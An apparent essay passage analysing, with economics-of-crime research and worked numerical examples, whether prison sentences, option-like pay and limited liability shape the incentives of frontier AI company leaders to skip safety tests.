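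*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) argues that the best prison term for the wealthy may be longer or shorter than the best term for the poor. It too assumes that a year in prison costs a wealthy person more, through lost income, so a shorter term is enough to deter them to the same degree. But because the state then pays for fewer years of prison to achieve that deterrence, it may be worth deterring the wealthy more strongly, with longer terms.

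They make two simplifications that matter a great deal for AI leaders. They ignore the limit on how long a person can spend in prison, and they assume both groups have the same range of possible gains from breaking the law. But an AI leader's gain usually grows with the size of their stake. If a shortcut raises a company's value by half, a founder with $20 billion in shares gains $10 billion, while an employee whose whole wealth is $20 million in shares gains $10 million.

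The founder is no harder to deter than the employee, even though the founder's gain is 1,000 times as large. If both have 40 years to live and face the same sentence, the break-even probability of prison under linear utility is about 67% for the founder and 68% for the employee. Under logarithmic utility it is 8% for the founder and 22% for the employee, because both gains raise spending by the same proportion but prison would cut the founder's spending by a larger proportion.

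### What people would pay for freedom

Researchers have tried to measure how much people value their liberty, and their estimates could in principle replace the invented $20,000.

Bail offers one way to do this, since defendants who can pay it stay free until their trial. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) used data from a randomised experiment in Philadelphia and found that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or about $4,000 a year. The paper suggests the figure is low partly because the defendants were especially poor and perhaps also unable to borrow.

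Bank robbers put a much higher price on avoiding prison. *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2018) studied 4,969 robberies in Italy between 2005 and 2007. A robber who stays in the bank for another minute collects more cash but is more likely to meet the police. Someone who leaves early, despite a good haul and a low risk, must dislike prison a lot. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used each robber's choice to estimate how much that person would pay to avoid prison once arrested. The median was between €67,000 and €130,000 per year of prison, depending on what robbers expect to collect and how much they discount the future. That range includes the roughly €75,000 a typical robber could steal in a year. Robbers whose skill let them collect cash twice as fast would pay an estimated 115% more to avoid prison, which supports Lott's view that people with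 more to earn lose more by going there.

Court cases give higher figures still. Cohen (2021), in *Pain, Suffering and Jury Awards*, analysed payments to 514 people who had successfully sued over wrongful convictions. The estimates imply $1.5 million for the first year in custody but about $350,000 for the tenth. If later years matter less, a 20-year sentence is less than four times as bad as a five-year one. The $20 billion example instead counts every year equally. But these awards compensate innocent people, and the high value of the first year may include the harm of being convicted. They also reflect what judges, juries and lawyers thought was fair afterwards, which may differ from what a person would have paid beforehand to stay free.

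None of these figures can simply be scaled up to a billionaire. Without scaling, 20 years at $4,000 a year come to $80,000, and nobody with $30 billion would choose 20 years in prison over paying that. Scaling by income gives very different answers depending on the study. Cohen puts prisoners' typical annual income before prison at between $13,800 and $26,300. The $4,000 figure is about a fifth of the middle of that range, and a fifth of $750 million a year for 20 years is $3 billion. The Italian robbers valued a year of freedom at roughly a whole year's takings, which would give $15 billion. If the leader stood to gain $10 billion, even certain prison would fail to deter them at the $3 billion figure, while at $15 billion the break-even probability would again be 67%, as in the linear calculation.

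Both kinds of scaling assume that the value of freedom rises in proportion to income, even at incomes tens of thousands of times larger than those in the studies. The robbers are also unusual, since people who dread prison are less likely to rob banks.

Four legal scholars ask people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, instead of putting a price on it. As they point out in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, a rich person can pay more than a poor person to avoid the same harm, so the amount they would pay depends on wealth as well as suffering. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (Stevenson and Mayson), the median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as suffering a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were very similar across social classes.

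That similarity points to a problem with the $20 billion example. Under logarithmic utility, a year in prison lowers the leader's utility by 10.53 units, but lowers it by only 0.92 for someone who lives on $50,000 a year. Someone living on exactly $20,000 would lose nothing, which is absurd. The surveys suggest that much of what makes jail bad, such as confinement and fear, is bad for everyone. A better model would add a fixed loss of utility for each year in prison to the loss from reduced spending. Any such addition would lower all the break-even probabilities, and it would matter most for people who are not yet rich. However, the respondents were imagining short stays in jail, and probably few of them were billionaires.

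### Shame, family, status and power

Some of the omitted harms would make prison a stronger threat. A conviction can ruin a reputation before anyone goes to prison. Cohen's data include a well-known local businessman who was wrongly convicted of burning down his own restaurant. He received no prison sentence, but a jury awarded him $3.5 million. He settled for $225,000 after an appeal, so the award is a very rough guide to the monetary value of damage to a reputation. A leader who depends on the trust of investors, employees and governments might have far more to lose.

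Prison also hurts the prisoner's family. Cohen cites a research review in which children with a parent in prison were more likely to have mental health problems and to fail at school, though prison may not be the cause in every case. Money could pay for childcare and frequent visits, but a parent who serves 20 years still misses their child's whole childhood.

Status and power, like control of the company, increase both the gain and the penalty. A leader who already spends as much as they like may want another $10 billion to overtake a rival, and that wish may not fade as the fortune grows. Utility would then be closer to linear in wealth, and the break-even probability would be higher. Prison takes away less from a leader who wants the money mostly for a cause, because they can still give it away from a cell.

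The Italian robberies give some idea of how much a calculation based on money can miss. Mastrobuoni and Rivers compared the cash that each robber could expect with the expected cost of prison. For the robberies to have been worthwhile, robbers must on average have gained at least €12,782 worth of satisfaction beyond the cash, or about one and a half times what the average robber took home. Mastrobuoni and Rivers suggest that some of this satisfaction may come from the rush of planning and carrying out a robbery, but the data would look much the same if robbers had underestimated their chance of arrest.

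## Does option-like pay weaken the threat of prison?

In the earlier calculations, the leader who took the shortcut was certain to gain $10 billion, and the only danger was a conviction. A real shortcut can also fail and ruin the company. Limited liability then caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. This payoff is option-like, meaning that it grows with success but stops falling once things go badly enough.

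### How limited liability splits a gamble

Suppose a leader owns a fifth of a company worth $100 billion. If the leader is careful, the stake stays at $20 billion. The leader could instead release a powerful model without the required tests. The model has a 60% chance of succeeding, which would raise the company's value to $175 billion and the leader's stake to $35 billion. There is a 40% chance that it does $1 trillion of damage to other people, who then sue. The company pays them everything it has, and its shares become worthless.

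The gamble earns the leader an average of $21 billion (60% of $35 billion), which is $1 billion more than being careful. But it is a terrible bet for society because, on average, the chance of success adds $45 billion to the company's value, while the chance of failure costs $400 billion.

If shareholders had to pay for all the damage, the leader's fifth of the bill would be $200 billion, and failure would leave the leader $180 billion in debt. On average, the gamble would leave the leader $51 billion in debt, so nobody would take it for the money. Under limited liability, failure leaves the leader with nothing instead of that $180 billion debt. The company pays $100 billion of the damage, and the victims or taxpayers bear the other $900 billion.

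Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that every frontier AI company is probably judgment-proof, because none could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than ten times what Anthropic was worth after its listing.

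Debt also lets shareholders pass losses to other people. Bebchuk (2009), a Harvard law professor, gave Congress the example of a bank with $100 of assets. Depositors and lenders supplied $96, and the parent company's shareholders own the other $4. Suppose the bank makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10. The bank breaks even on average, but its shareholders gain $10 if the bet succeeds and lose only $4 if it fails, so they come out $3 ahead on average. The people an AI company might harm are like the bank's lenders, except that they never agreed to the risk and earn no interest for it.

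A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose an executive receives an option with a strike price of $100 when the shares also cost $100. If the price is $150 when the option expires, the executive makes $50. If it is $50, the executive makes nothing, while someone who owned a share has lost $50. The two payoffs have the same form:

option = max(share price − strike price, 0)

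shares = max(company's assets − debts and damages, 0)

An executive with options is protected from losses in two ways, and Bebchuk notes that options give an even stronger incentive to gamble than shares do.

A milestone award pays nothing until the company reaches a target. *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) points out that this payoff is also option-like. If an award requires the company to triple in value, the executive gets nothing from it whether the company doubles, stands still or collapses. As far as the award is concerned, the executive loses nothing by risking a collapse for a small chance of tripling.

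### What prison adds

Suppose now that the leader may go to prison if the gamble fails. Let p be the chance of prison after failure and d the disutility of the sentence in dollars. A leader who values every dollar equally will be careful if:

0.6 × $35 billion − 0.4 × p × d < $20 billion

This simplifies to p × d > $2.5 billion. If prison were certain after failure, the sentence would have to be worse than losing $2.5 billion. With a 50% chance of prison, it would have to be worse than losing $5 billion, and with a 10% chance, worse than losing $25 billion.

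Prison can deter this leader even though a fine after the disaster cannot. The leader would have almost nothing left to pay a fine with, but a prison sentence would make failure worse than just losing the money. Limited liability does not protect anyone from prison.

But the prison sentence begins after the leader has lost the fortune. Suppose the leader has $100 million outside the company, enough to spend $2.5 million a year for 40 years. If, as before, a year in prison is as good as a free year with $20,000 to spend, a 20-year sentence costs this leader just under $50 million. That is a fiftieth of what is needed to deter the gamble, even if prison is certain. The same sentence would cost a leader who had won the gamble about $17.5 billion.

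The threat of prison can therefore deter the leader only if losing liberty is itself very bad, apart from any loss of luxury, and it probably is. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents rated jail about equally bad across social classes, which suggests that a ruined billionaire would still dread it. A person with $20 billion would surely give up $2.5 billion to avoid 20 certain years in prison. It is much less clear whether they would consider those years worse than losing $25 billion, which is more than they own. Many people would rather be poor and free than rich and in prison, but the threat works on a leader who feels this way only if they take a 10% chance of prison seriously.

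A conduct offence avoids part of this problem, because prosecutors can also charge a leader whose gamble succeeded. That leader has far more to lose because he or she has a fortune to enjoy. If the chance of prison is the same after success and failure, a chance of about 9.5% is enough to deter the leader, even counting only the lost spending.

Selling shares early also makes prison a stronger deterrent. If the leader first sells a quarter of the stake for $5 billion, failure would no longer mean ruin, so prison would take away 20 years of comfortable spending. If we again count only spending, a 74% chance of prison after failure would then be enough to deter the leader, whereas without the sale even certain prison was not enough.

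### When option-like pay makes people more careful

Few people value every dollar equally, and a leader with logarithmic utility would refuse this gamble even if it were legal. Winning would raise the leader's spending by 75%, while losing would cut it by more than 99%. With $100 million outside the company, the leader would accept only if the chance of success were above 90%. Selling a quarter of the shares first would lower that threshold to 76%, because the leader would have more money to fall back on.

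Options can strengthen this caution. In 2004 the economist Stephen Ross distinguished two effects, which Shue and Townsend call the convexity effect and the magnification effect. The convexity effect is the incentive to gamble that comes from not sharing in losses. The magnification effect reduces that incentive, because options also make a person's wealth more sensitive to the share price. If the strike price is $20 and the share price falls from $100 to $60, the share loses 40% of its value, but the option's payoff falls from $80 to $40, a loss of 50%. A risk-averse executive whose wealth is mostly in such options therefore has reason to be more careful than one who owns the same value of shares.

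Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which a risk-averse manager controls a set of assets and receives an option on them. The manager sometimes takes less risk than they would with their own money, and giving them more options makes them reduce risk further. But as the value of the assets approaches zero, the risk the manager chooses rises without limit.

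An AI leader whose company is about to lose to a rival might be in that position. If careful conduct would leave a stake of only $1 billion instead of $20 billion, the same gamble improves the average result by $20 billion. To deter a leader who values every dollar equally, p × d would have to exceed $50 billion, 20 times as much as before. Even the leader with logarithmic utility would now accept the gamble if the chance of success were above 41%. A threat of prison that deters the head of a prosperous company might therefore fail if the company fell far behind.

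### Musk's SpaceX awards

Elon Musk's options have a strike price of $8.39, far below the roughly $160 at which the shares traded in June. If the share price fell by 10%, the options would lose about 10.5% of their value, so they give him almost the same incentives as shares.

The Mars award is different because it pays nothing for moderate success. *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026) valued Musk's existing shares at about $700 billion if SpaceX listed at $1.75 trillion. The award could be worth another $600 billion if the company reached its top target of $7.5 trillion.

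Suppose Musk could stake all of SpaceX on one gamble. Success would meet every condition of the award and raise the value of his existing shares to about $3 trillion. Failure would make the company worthless. If he valued every dollar equally, the award would lower the minimum chance of success he would accept from 23% to 19%. If he had logarithmic utility and $100 billion outside SpaceX (an invented figure), the award would lower it from 61% to 58%.

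The award therefore encourages Musk to take risks, but only a little, because he already owns so many ordinary shares. The effect would be very large for a newly hired chief executive who held only the award.

### Do executives with options take more risks?

Boards may grant more options when a company has promising but risky projects, so a correlation between options and risk-taking doesn't show that options cause it. To address this problem, Shue and Townsend used the schedules on which boards grant options. Many boards set grants in cycles of about two years. Under one common type of plan, the value of the grants stays the same within a cycle and tends to jump when the next one begins. They predicted the timing of these jumps from the length of earlier cycles, so the jumps were unlikely to be responses to sudden opportunities.

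They studied chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies between 1992 and 2010. When a chief executive received 10% more new options, the company's share price became 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile. A second method, based on market movements that changed the value of some executives' grants but not others', gave similar results. On average, the incentive to gamble outweighed the caution that Ross and Carpenter described. But most of the extra volatility came from company borrowing, and the effect on investment was small and generally not statistically significant. A chief executive whose company borrows more to increase the value of their options might still refuse to break a safety law.

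### Option-like pay and accounting fraud

Most research on whether pay encourages crime has looked at accounting fraud. In *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) compared companies that the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies it had not accused. They found no consistent evidence that executives' shares and options were associated with fraud.

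*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) argues that many earlier studies measured the wrong thing. It distinguishes delta, the amount an executive gains when the share price rises by 1%, from vega, the amount gained when the price becomes more volatile. A large holding of ordinary shares has a high delta and almost no vega. Options with a strike price close to the current share price have a high vega, because their owner gains more from a big rise than they lose from an equally big fall.

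Armstrong and colleagues studied 20,445 annual observations of 2,446 companies from 1992 to 2009. Companies whose top executives had a high vega misreported more often. Once the researchers took vega into account, delta generally made no further difference. Moving from the lowest tenth of companies by vega to the highest raised the chance of SEC action over that year's accounts by about 2 percentage points, against an average of 2%. It raised the chance that the company later had to correct its accounts because of fraud or misrepresentation by 3 points, against an average of 3%. When the researchers paired companies that were similar in 18 other respects, those with a high vega were about 50% more likely to misreport on either measure.

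Judging by these results, the nearly all-stock holdings of Anthropic's founders look less dangerous than a large grant of new options would. But shares behave much more like options when a failure could bankrupt the company. A study of ordinary accounting fraud would reveal little about that situation, because most companies survive such fraud.

Later work has disputed whether vega causes the misconduct. In an article for Duke University (2020), Michael Mayberry, Hyun Jong Park and Tian Xu report that they reproduced the 2013 result, but that it disappeared when they accounted for growth opportunities and how hard each company was to monitor. They also examined an accounting change that led companies to grant fewer options, and again found no link between these incentives and manipulated accounts. One explanation for the 2013 result is that people who tolerate risk seek out jobs with option-heavy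 pay, and would be more likely to manipulate accounts anyway. Frontier AI companies have enormous growth opportunities and do work that outsiders struggle to check, so option-like pay and misconduct could easily appear together there without one causing the other.

*Who did it matters* (Davidson, 2022) compared individuals instead of companies. Among 1,805 executives, those implicated in fraud had stronger equity incentives than uninvolved colleagues at the same company. The uninvolved colleagues had about the same incentives as executives at honest companies, which may explain why some studies of whole companies found nothing. The implicated executives had higher delta as well as higher vega, so a large holding of ordinary shares may matter after all. But the comparison cannot rule out that bolder people both negotiate riskier pay and commit more fraud.

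### How far accounting fraud resembles a safety decision

False accounts and skipped safety tests can both raise the share price now and cause a collapse later. Armstrong and colleagues cite research in which companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as a result of SEC enforcement. Two of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that there is no easy way to design pay that encourages only the right kinds of risk. The same appetite for risk that leads a manager to fund a bold new product may also lead to misreporting.

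But fraud differs greatly from the reckless release of an AI model. An executive who invents revenue knows that it is false, while a leader who skips tests may believe that the model is safe. Fraud mainly hurts the company's own investors, so limited liability shifts much less of the loss onto strangers. The gain from fraud also tends to vanish once the fraud is discovered, whereas an early release might win customers permanently. The closest match in AI would be a leader who lies to a regulator about test results, so the fraud studies are more useful for predicting such lies than honest but reckless releases.

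Industrial pollution is a better comparison for harm to outsiders. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. They spent less on pollution-control equipment and did not appear to produce more. This is good evidence that companies take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, and cutting spending on pollution control is quite similar to cutting safety tests. The paper also suggests that the effect depended on how executives were paid and on the risk of insolvency.

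Making leaders more loyal to their shareholders would not solve this problem. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2009) criticised reforms after the financial crisis that tried to align bank executives' interests with those of shareholders, because shareholders benefited from gambles whose losses fell on lenders and the government. In the $35 billion example, the shareholders as a group gain $5 billion on average from the unsafe release, so a loyal leader would choose it. The paper's argument is about incentives, however, and researchers disagree about whether banks whose chief executives had more options did worse in the 2008 crisis.

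In the study closest to a product-safety decision, Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011. Their companies sold food, medicines or medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, reports that they counted only recalls of products that could harm people's health. Chief executives who received more of their pay in options had more recalls the following year. According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If the increase is relative, a 10% chance would become 13.5%. But most recalls follow mistakes rather than crimes, and some may reflect caution, since a careful company might withdraw a product that others would keep selling.

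*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports an exception for founders who were still chief executives. Options had almost no effect on them, perhaps because they wanted to protect the companies they had built. Morgenson adds that such executives often own many shares and may see their reputations as tied to the company. Both explanations could apply to AI founders. But AI founders may believe that slowing down would destroy their companies, whereas founders of food or medical companies can usually protect theirs by slowing down.

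## Are these leaders risk-seeking, and what deters people who are?

Founders bet their companies to stay ahead of rivals for different reasons, and enjoying risk is only one of them. A law that stops one founder may therefore have no effect on another.

A risk-seeking person prefers a gamble to a certain outcome of the same average value. A leader who is risk-seeking about money would rather have an even chance of $10 billion or $30 billion than a certain $20 billion. One with linear utility is risk-neutral and would have no preference between the gamble and the certain sum.

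A person who avoids risk with money may still be risk-seeking about prison, meaning they would rather face an even chance of eight or 12 years than a certain 10. Someone who insures their house and keeps their savings in government bonds could have this preference if the last few years of a long sentence seemed to matter much less than the first few.

Overconfidence is a mistaken belief, and it can affect even people who hate risk. If the true chance of prison is 10% and a leader puts it at 2%, the leader weighs an expected penalty only a fifth as large as the legislature intended. Where the offence requires that harm actually occur, underestimating the chance of harm has the same effect.

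### How the dread of prison grows with the sentence

Legislatures can raise the expected penalty by making punishment more likely or more severe. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) shows that which is better depends on how the disutility of imprisonment grows with sentence length. Its example starts with a 50% chance of a 10-year sentence and raises either the chance to 60% or the sentence to 12 years.

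The disutility of prison may rise in proportion to the length of the sentence. If each year reduces the prisoner's utility by 3 units, a 50% chance of a 10-year sentence carries an expected penalty of 0.5 × 10 × 3, or 15 units. Raising the chance to 60% or the sentence to 12 years increases the penalty to 18, so in this case certainty and severity deter equally well.

Some people find each year in prison harder to bear than the last, perhaps because they grow more distant from their family. For them, the disutility of a sentence rises faster than its length. Suppose disutility equals the number of years squared, and a crime carries a 50% chance of a 10-year sentence. The expected disutility is then 50. Raising the chance by a fifth, to 60%, increases it to 60, while lengthening the sentence by a fifth, to 12 years, increases it to 72. A longer sentence therefore deters these people more than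 a proportionally equal increase in the chance of prison.

If the worst of prison comes early, disutility rises less than proportionally with the length of the sentence. Prisoners may get used to prison, and much of the humiliation and stigma comes from having gone there at all. Suppose the first year brings 200 units of disutility and each later year brings 10. A 50% chance of a 10-year sentence then has an expected disutility of 145 units. Lengthening the sentence to 12 years raises that to only 155, while increasing the chance to 60% raises it to 174.

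Polinsky and Shavell think white-collar offenders probably fit this last pattern, because their stigma and lost earning power depend relatively little on how long they serve. Cohen's wrongful-conviction payments also fit this pattern, since they were much higher for the first year in custody than for the tenth. An AI leader may have another reason to dread the early years most. Someone who expects the race for advanced AI to finish within five years would miss all of it during a five-year sentence, and another 15 years would add much less to that loss.

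The pattern also determines how much a state can save on enforcement by lengthening sentences. If a state that catches 30% of offenders raises a four-year sentence to five years, it can let that rate fall to 24% without losing deterrence when disutility is proportional to the sentence, and to 19.2% when disutility is the square of the sentence. When the first year is the worst, the rate can fall only to 28.75%, and the state pays for more years of prison in total. In one of the paper's numerical examples of this kind, the best policy is a one-year sentence with an 11% chance of punishment, although the law would allow 30 years. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that the longest possible sentence need not be the best.

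### Ten years or twenty?

People also tend to care less about things that will happen far in the future. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which each year in prison costs 10 units at the time, and the offender discounts the future at 25% a year. Next year's suffering then counts for 10 divided by 1.25, or 8 units today, and the year after that for 6.4. With s years in prison and a discount rate of r, the total is:

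d(s) = 10 × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^s] / [1 − 1/(1 + r)]

A 10-year sentence is a penalty of 44.63 units, so a 50% chance of it gives an expected penalty of 22.32. Raising the chance by 20%, to 60%, increases the expected penalty to 26.78, while raising the sentence by 20%, to 12 years, increases it only to 23.28.

Under the same formula, raising a sentence from 10 years to 20 increases its disutility from 44.63 to 49.42, or by about 11%. The table compares this increase with those for the other patterns. Its last column gives the chance of a 10-year sentence that would deter a leader as much as a 10% chance of 20 years.

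| How the leader sees prison | Extra deterrence from doubling 10 years to 20 | Equivalent chance of 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year equally bad, no discounting | 100% | 20% |
| Disutility equal to years squared | 300% | 40% |
| First year costs 200, later years 10 | 34% | 13.4% |
| Every year equally bad, discounted at 5% | 61% | 16.1% |
| Every year equally bad, discounted at 10% | 39% | 13.9% |
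| Every year equally bad, discounted at 25% | 11% | 11.1% |

Catching one more offender in every 90 would deter the leader who discounts the future at 25% as much as adding a decade to the sentence.

Convicted criminals seem to discount the future even more steeply than this. *Deterrence and the Optimal Use of Prison, Parole, and Probation* (Polinsky and Riskind, 2017) cites Mastrobuoni and Rivers' estimate that offenders value a year from now only 74% as much as the present. At that rate, doubling a 10-year sentence increases its deterrent effect by 5%. The paper also cites research in which people with discount rates of 58% or more were significantly more likely to commit crimes. But a founder who has spent years building a company before selling any shares is probably much more patient than these offenders. If the founder's discount rate is between 5% and 10%, doubling the sentence increases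 its deterrent effect by between 39% and 61%.

Delay also weakens the threat. At a 25% discount rate, each year between the offence and the start of the sentence reduces the deterrent weight of the whole penalty by a fifth. Bringing the case to court a year sooner would therefore deter this leader more than doubling the sentence would. The earlier trial would have little effect on a leader who discounts at 5%.

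The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act provides for up to 20 years in prison, which also leaves the judge a choice, so a leader might imagine an even chance of 20 years or probation. At a 25% discount rate, that prospect is a burden of about 24.7 units, ignoring the burden of probation, against 44.6 for a certain 10 years. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that more uniform sentences tend to better deter people for whom later years in prison matter less. Uncertainty about the sentence strengthens the threat for someone who finds each year worse than the last.

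### Does responding to certainty make someone risk-seeking?

In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria wrote that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts widely agreed, and concluded from this that offenders must be risk-seeking.

*Identifying Criminals’ Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2016) explains the reasoning with an example in which an offender faces a 50% chance of paying a $500 fine. Raising the chance to 60% or raising the fine to $600 would each bring the average cost to $300. The higher fine leaves a wider gap between paying and escaping the fine, so someone who dislikes risk will find it worse. Anyone who is deterred more by the higher chance must therefore be risk-seeking.

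This would mean that criminals differ from most people, who generally avoid financial risk. Michael Block and Robert Lind offered a milder explanation in 1975. They modeled offenders as risk-averse about money but risk-seeking about prison sentences, which is enough to make the certainty of punishment a better deterrent than its severity. Ordinary discounting of the future has the same effect, so an offender who responds more to certainty may be no more reckless than anyone else.

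*On criminals' risk attitudes* (Neilson and Winter, 1997) shows that Becker's conclusion also depends on the usual assumption that people weigh each outcome by its exact probability and value money the same way in every situation. A convict may enjoy a fortune less than a free person would, for example because old friends stay away. And people may barely distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a two-in-a-million chance, so the leader in the earlier calculation whose break-even probability was 1 in 37,500 might treat such a small chance as zero.

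The loss of illegal gains gives another reason to respond to certainty. In Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, the offender loses a proportion α of the gain on being caught. For someone who values every dollar equally, the crime is worth:

b − p × α × b − p × s

Here b is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and s is the cost of the punishment in dollars. Raising p increases both the expected loss of the gain and the expected punishment, while raising s increases only the expected punishment. If a shortcut is worth $2 billion, the leader would pay $4 billion to avoid the sentence, and there is a 20% chance of losing both the gain and their liberty, the expected loss is $1.2 billion. Raising the chance by a fifth, to 24%, increases the expected loss to $1.44 billion, but making the sentence a fifth worse increases it only to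 $1.36 billion. The difference grows with the size of the gain, so the certainty of punishment matters especially when a fortune is at stake. Klick and Mungan add that prison has a similar effect even if the state takes no money, because the prisoner has to wait to enjoy the gain.

*Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2015) shows that offenders who discount future gains can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they are risk-averse and find each year of prison worse than the one before.

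The evidence for Beccaria's claim is weaker than its reputation suggests. Researchers often cite a 1991 study of Californian offenders by Jeffrey Grogger, but Mungan and Klick object that it inferred each person's expectations from their own record of arrests, convictions and sentences. They find an experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety more convincing, in which students and prisoners in Arizona could rig bids for real money. The students responded more to the size of the penalty, and the prisoners more to its likelihood. Both groups appeared risk-averse, though, when they answered hypothetical questions. An AI executive might well behave more like the students.

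Another laboratory experiment was designed to exclude stigma and discounting of the future. Risk-averse participants responded more to the severity of punishment than to its certainty, as the theory predicts, but risk-seeking participants generally did not respond more to certainty. Raising the chance of punishment may therefore be a poor way to deter people who are driven purely by a love of risk. Its main advantage with AI leaders is that it also deters people who discount the future, fear disgrace or expect to lose their gains.

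### Gambling to avoid a loss

The same person can avoid risk in one situation and seek it in another. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four in five took the certain sum. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, although its average loss was larger.

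Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or expected to have. The second billion lost hurts less than the first, so a person facing a sure loss may gamble to avoid it.

A leader with a $20 billion stake might face a rival who is about to release a better model. Running the required tests would cut the stake to $10 billion, while releasing immediately would either save the full $20 billion or ruin the company. With logarithmic utility and $100 million outside the company, the leader would release immediately only if the chance of ruin were below 13%. Under prospect theory, with the curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a leader who still thinks of the $20 billion as theirs would accept up to a 54% chance of ruin.

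The option-like payoffs described earlier also encourage leaders to gamble when they fall behind, because they have less to lose. Under prospect theory, even an extremely rich leader may gamble just because a rival has become richer or is about to. The leader's reference point might be last month's share price or first place in the race.

Prospect theory has mixed implications for whether the threat of prison deters leaders. People dislike losses about twice as much as they like equal gains, so a contented leader should weigh prison heavily against a shortcut that would make them richer. But if the shortcut would prevent a loss, the leader feels both sides of the choice as losses, and prison no longer gets this extra weight. People also tend to overweight small probabilities when they are told the odds, which would help deterrence. But when they learn the odds from experience, they often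 underweight rare events, so a leader who has never known an executive to go to prison may underweight that risk.

The original experiments used hypothetical choices over modest sums, but there is also some evidence from companies. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas reported in 1988 that, among American companies earning less than their industry's median, those with lower returns tended to have more volatile returns. Above the median, companies with higher returns tended to have more volatile returns. Prospect theory predicts this if managers compare themselves with their competitors, but volatile businesses might also do badly for other reasons.

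### Overconfident founders and executives

People who start companies are often very confident. In a survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs published in 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg found that 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third considered success certain. They were less optimistic about other businesses like their own.

Evidence that founders enjoy risk is less consistent. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives and reported in 2013 that American chief executives were more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general population. The same year, Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee published experiments in which 700 Chinese entrepreneurs were about as willing as other people to bet on ordinary lotteries, but more willing to take chances when the result depended on competing with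 others or trusting them. The Chinese result may be more relevant to an AI race, where much of the uncertainty comes from what rivals will do.

Overconfidence can lead to crime gradually. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman examined 49 companies that the SEC had disciplined for misstating their accounts. Only about a quarter of the cases seemed to involve an intent to deceive from the start. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected excessive optimism and was not necessarily deliberate. When the expected profits failed to appear, executives had to admit the error or hide it with larger misstatements. In larger samples, Schrand and Zechman also found that overconfident executives were more likely to make that first optimistic misstatement.

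An AI leader could get into similar trouble after promising a regulator, in good faith, that a new model will pass its safety tests. Suppose the model fails months later, after customers have signed contracts and investors have heard the release date. The leader then has to delay the release or conceal the results. A threat of prison would have had little effect on the original promise, because the leader saw no crime in it. It might still prevent the concealment, but by then the leader has much more to lose by being honest.

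If a leader mistakenly thinks the chance of prison is zero, a 20-year sentence deters them no more than a 10-year one, and lengthening the sentence does little to correct the mistake. Evidence that changes the belief, such as a visible inspection or the prosecution of a competitor, could have a much larger effect.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, formerly the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Forbes once estimated his fortune at more than $20 billion. He was unusually explicit about his attitude to risk. On Twitter in December 2020, he discussed a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. A person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility should bet about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would bet more like $50,000, because "my utility function isn't really logarithmic. It's closer to linear." He planned to give most of his money away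 and thought further billions could do nearly as much good as the first.

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to play and to keep playing. After 10 rounds, the average value of the world would have risen by about 22%, but the chance that it still existed would be about 1 in 840. Strictly speaking, this is extreme risk neutrality, because a risk-seeking person would also accept some games that lose on average.

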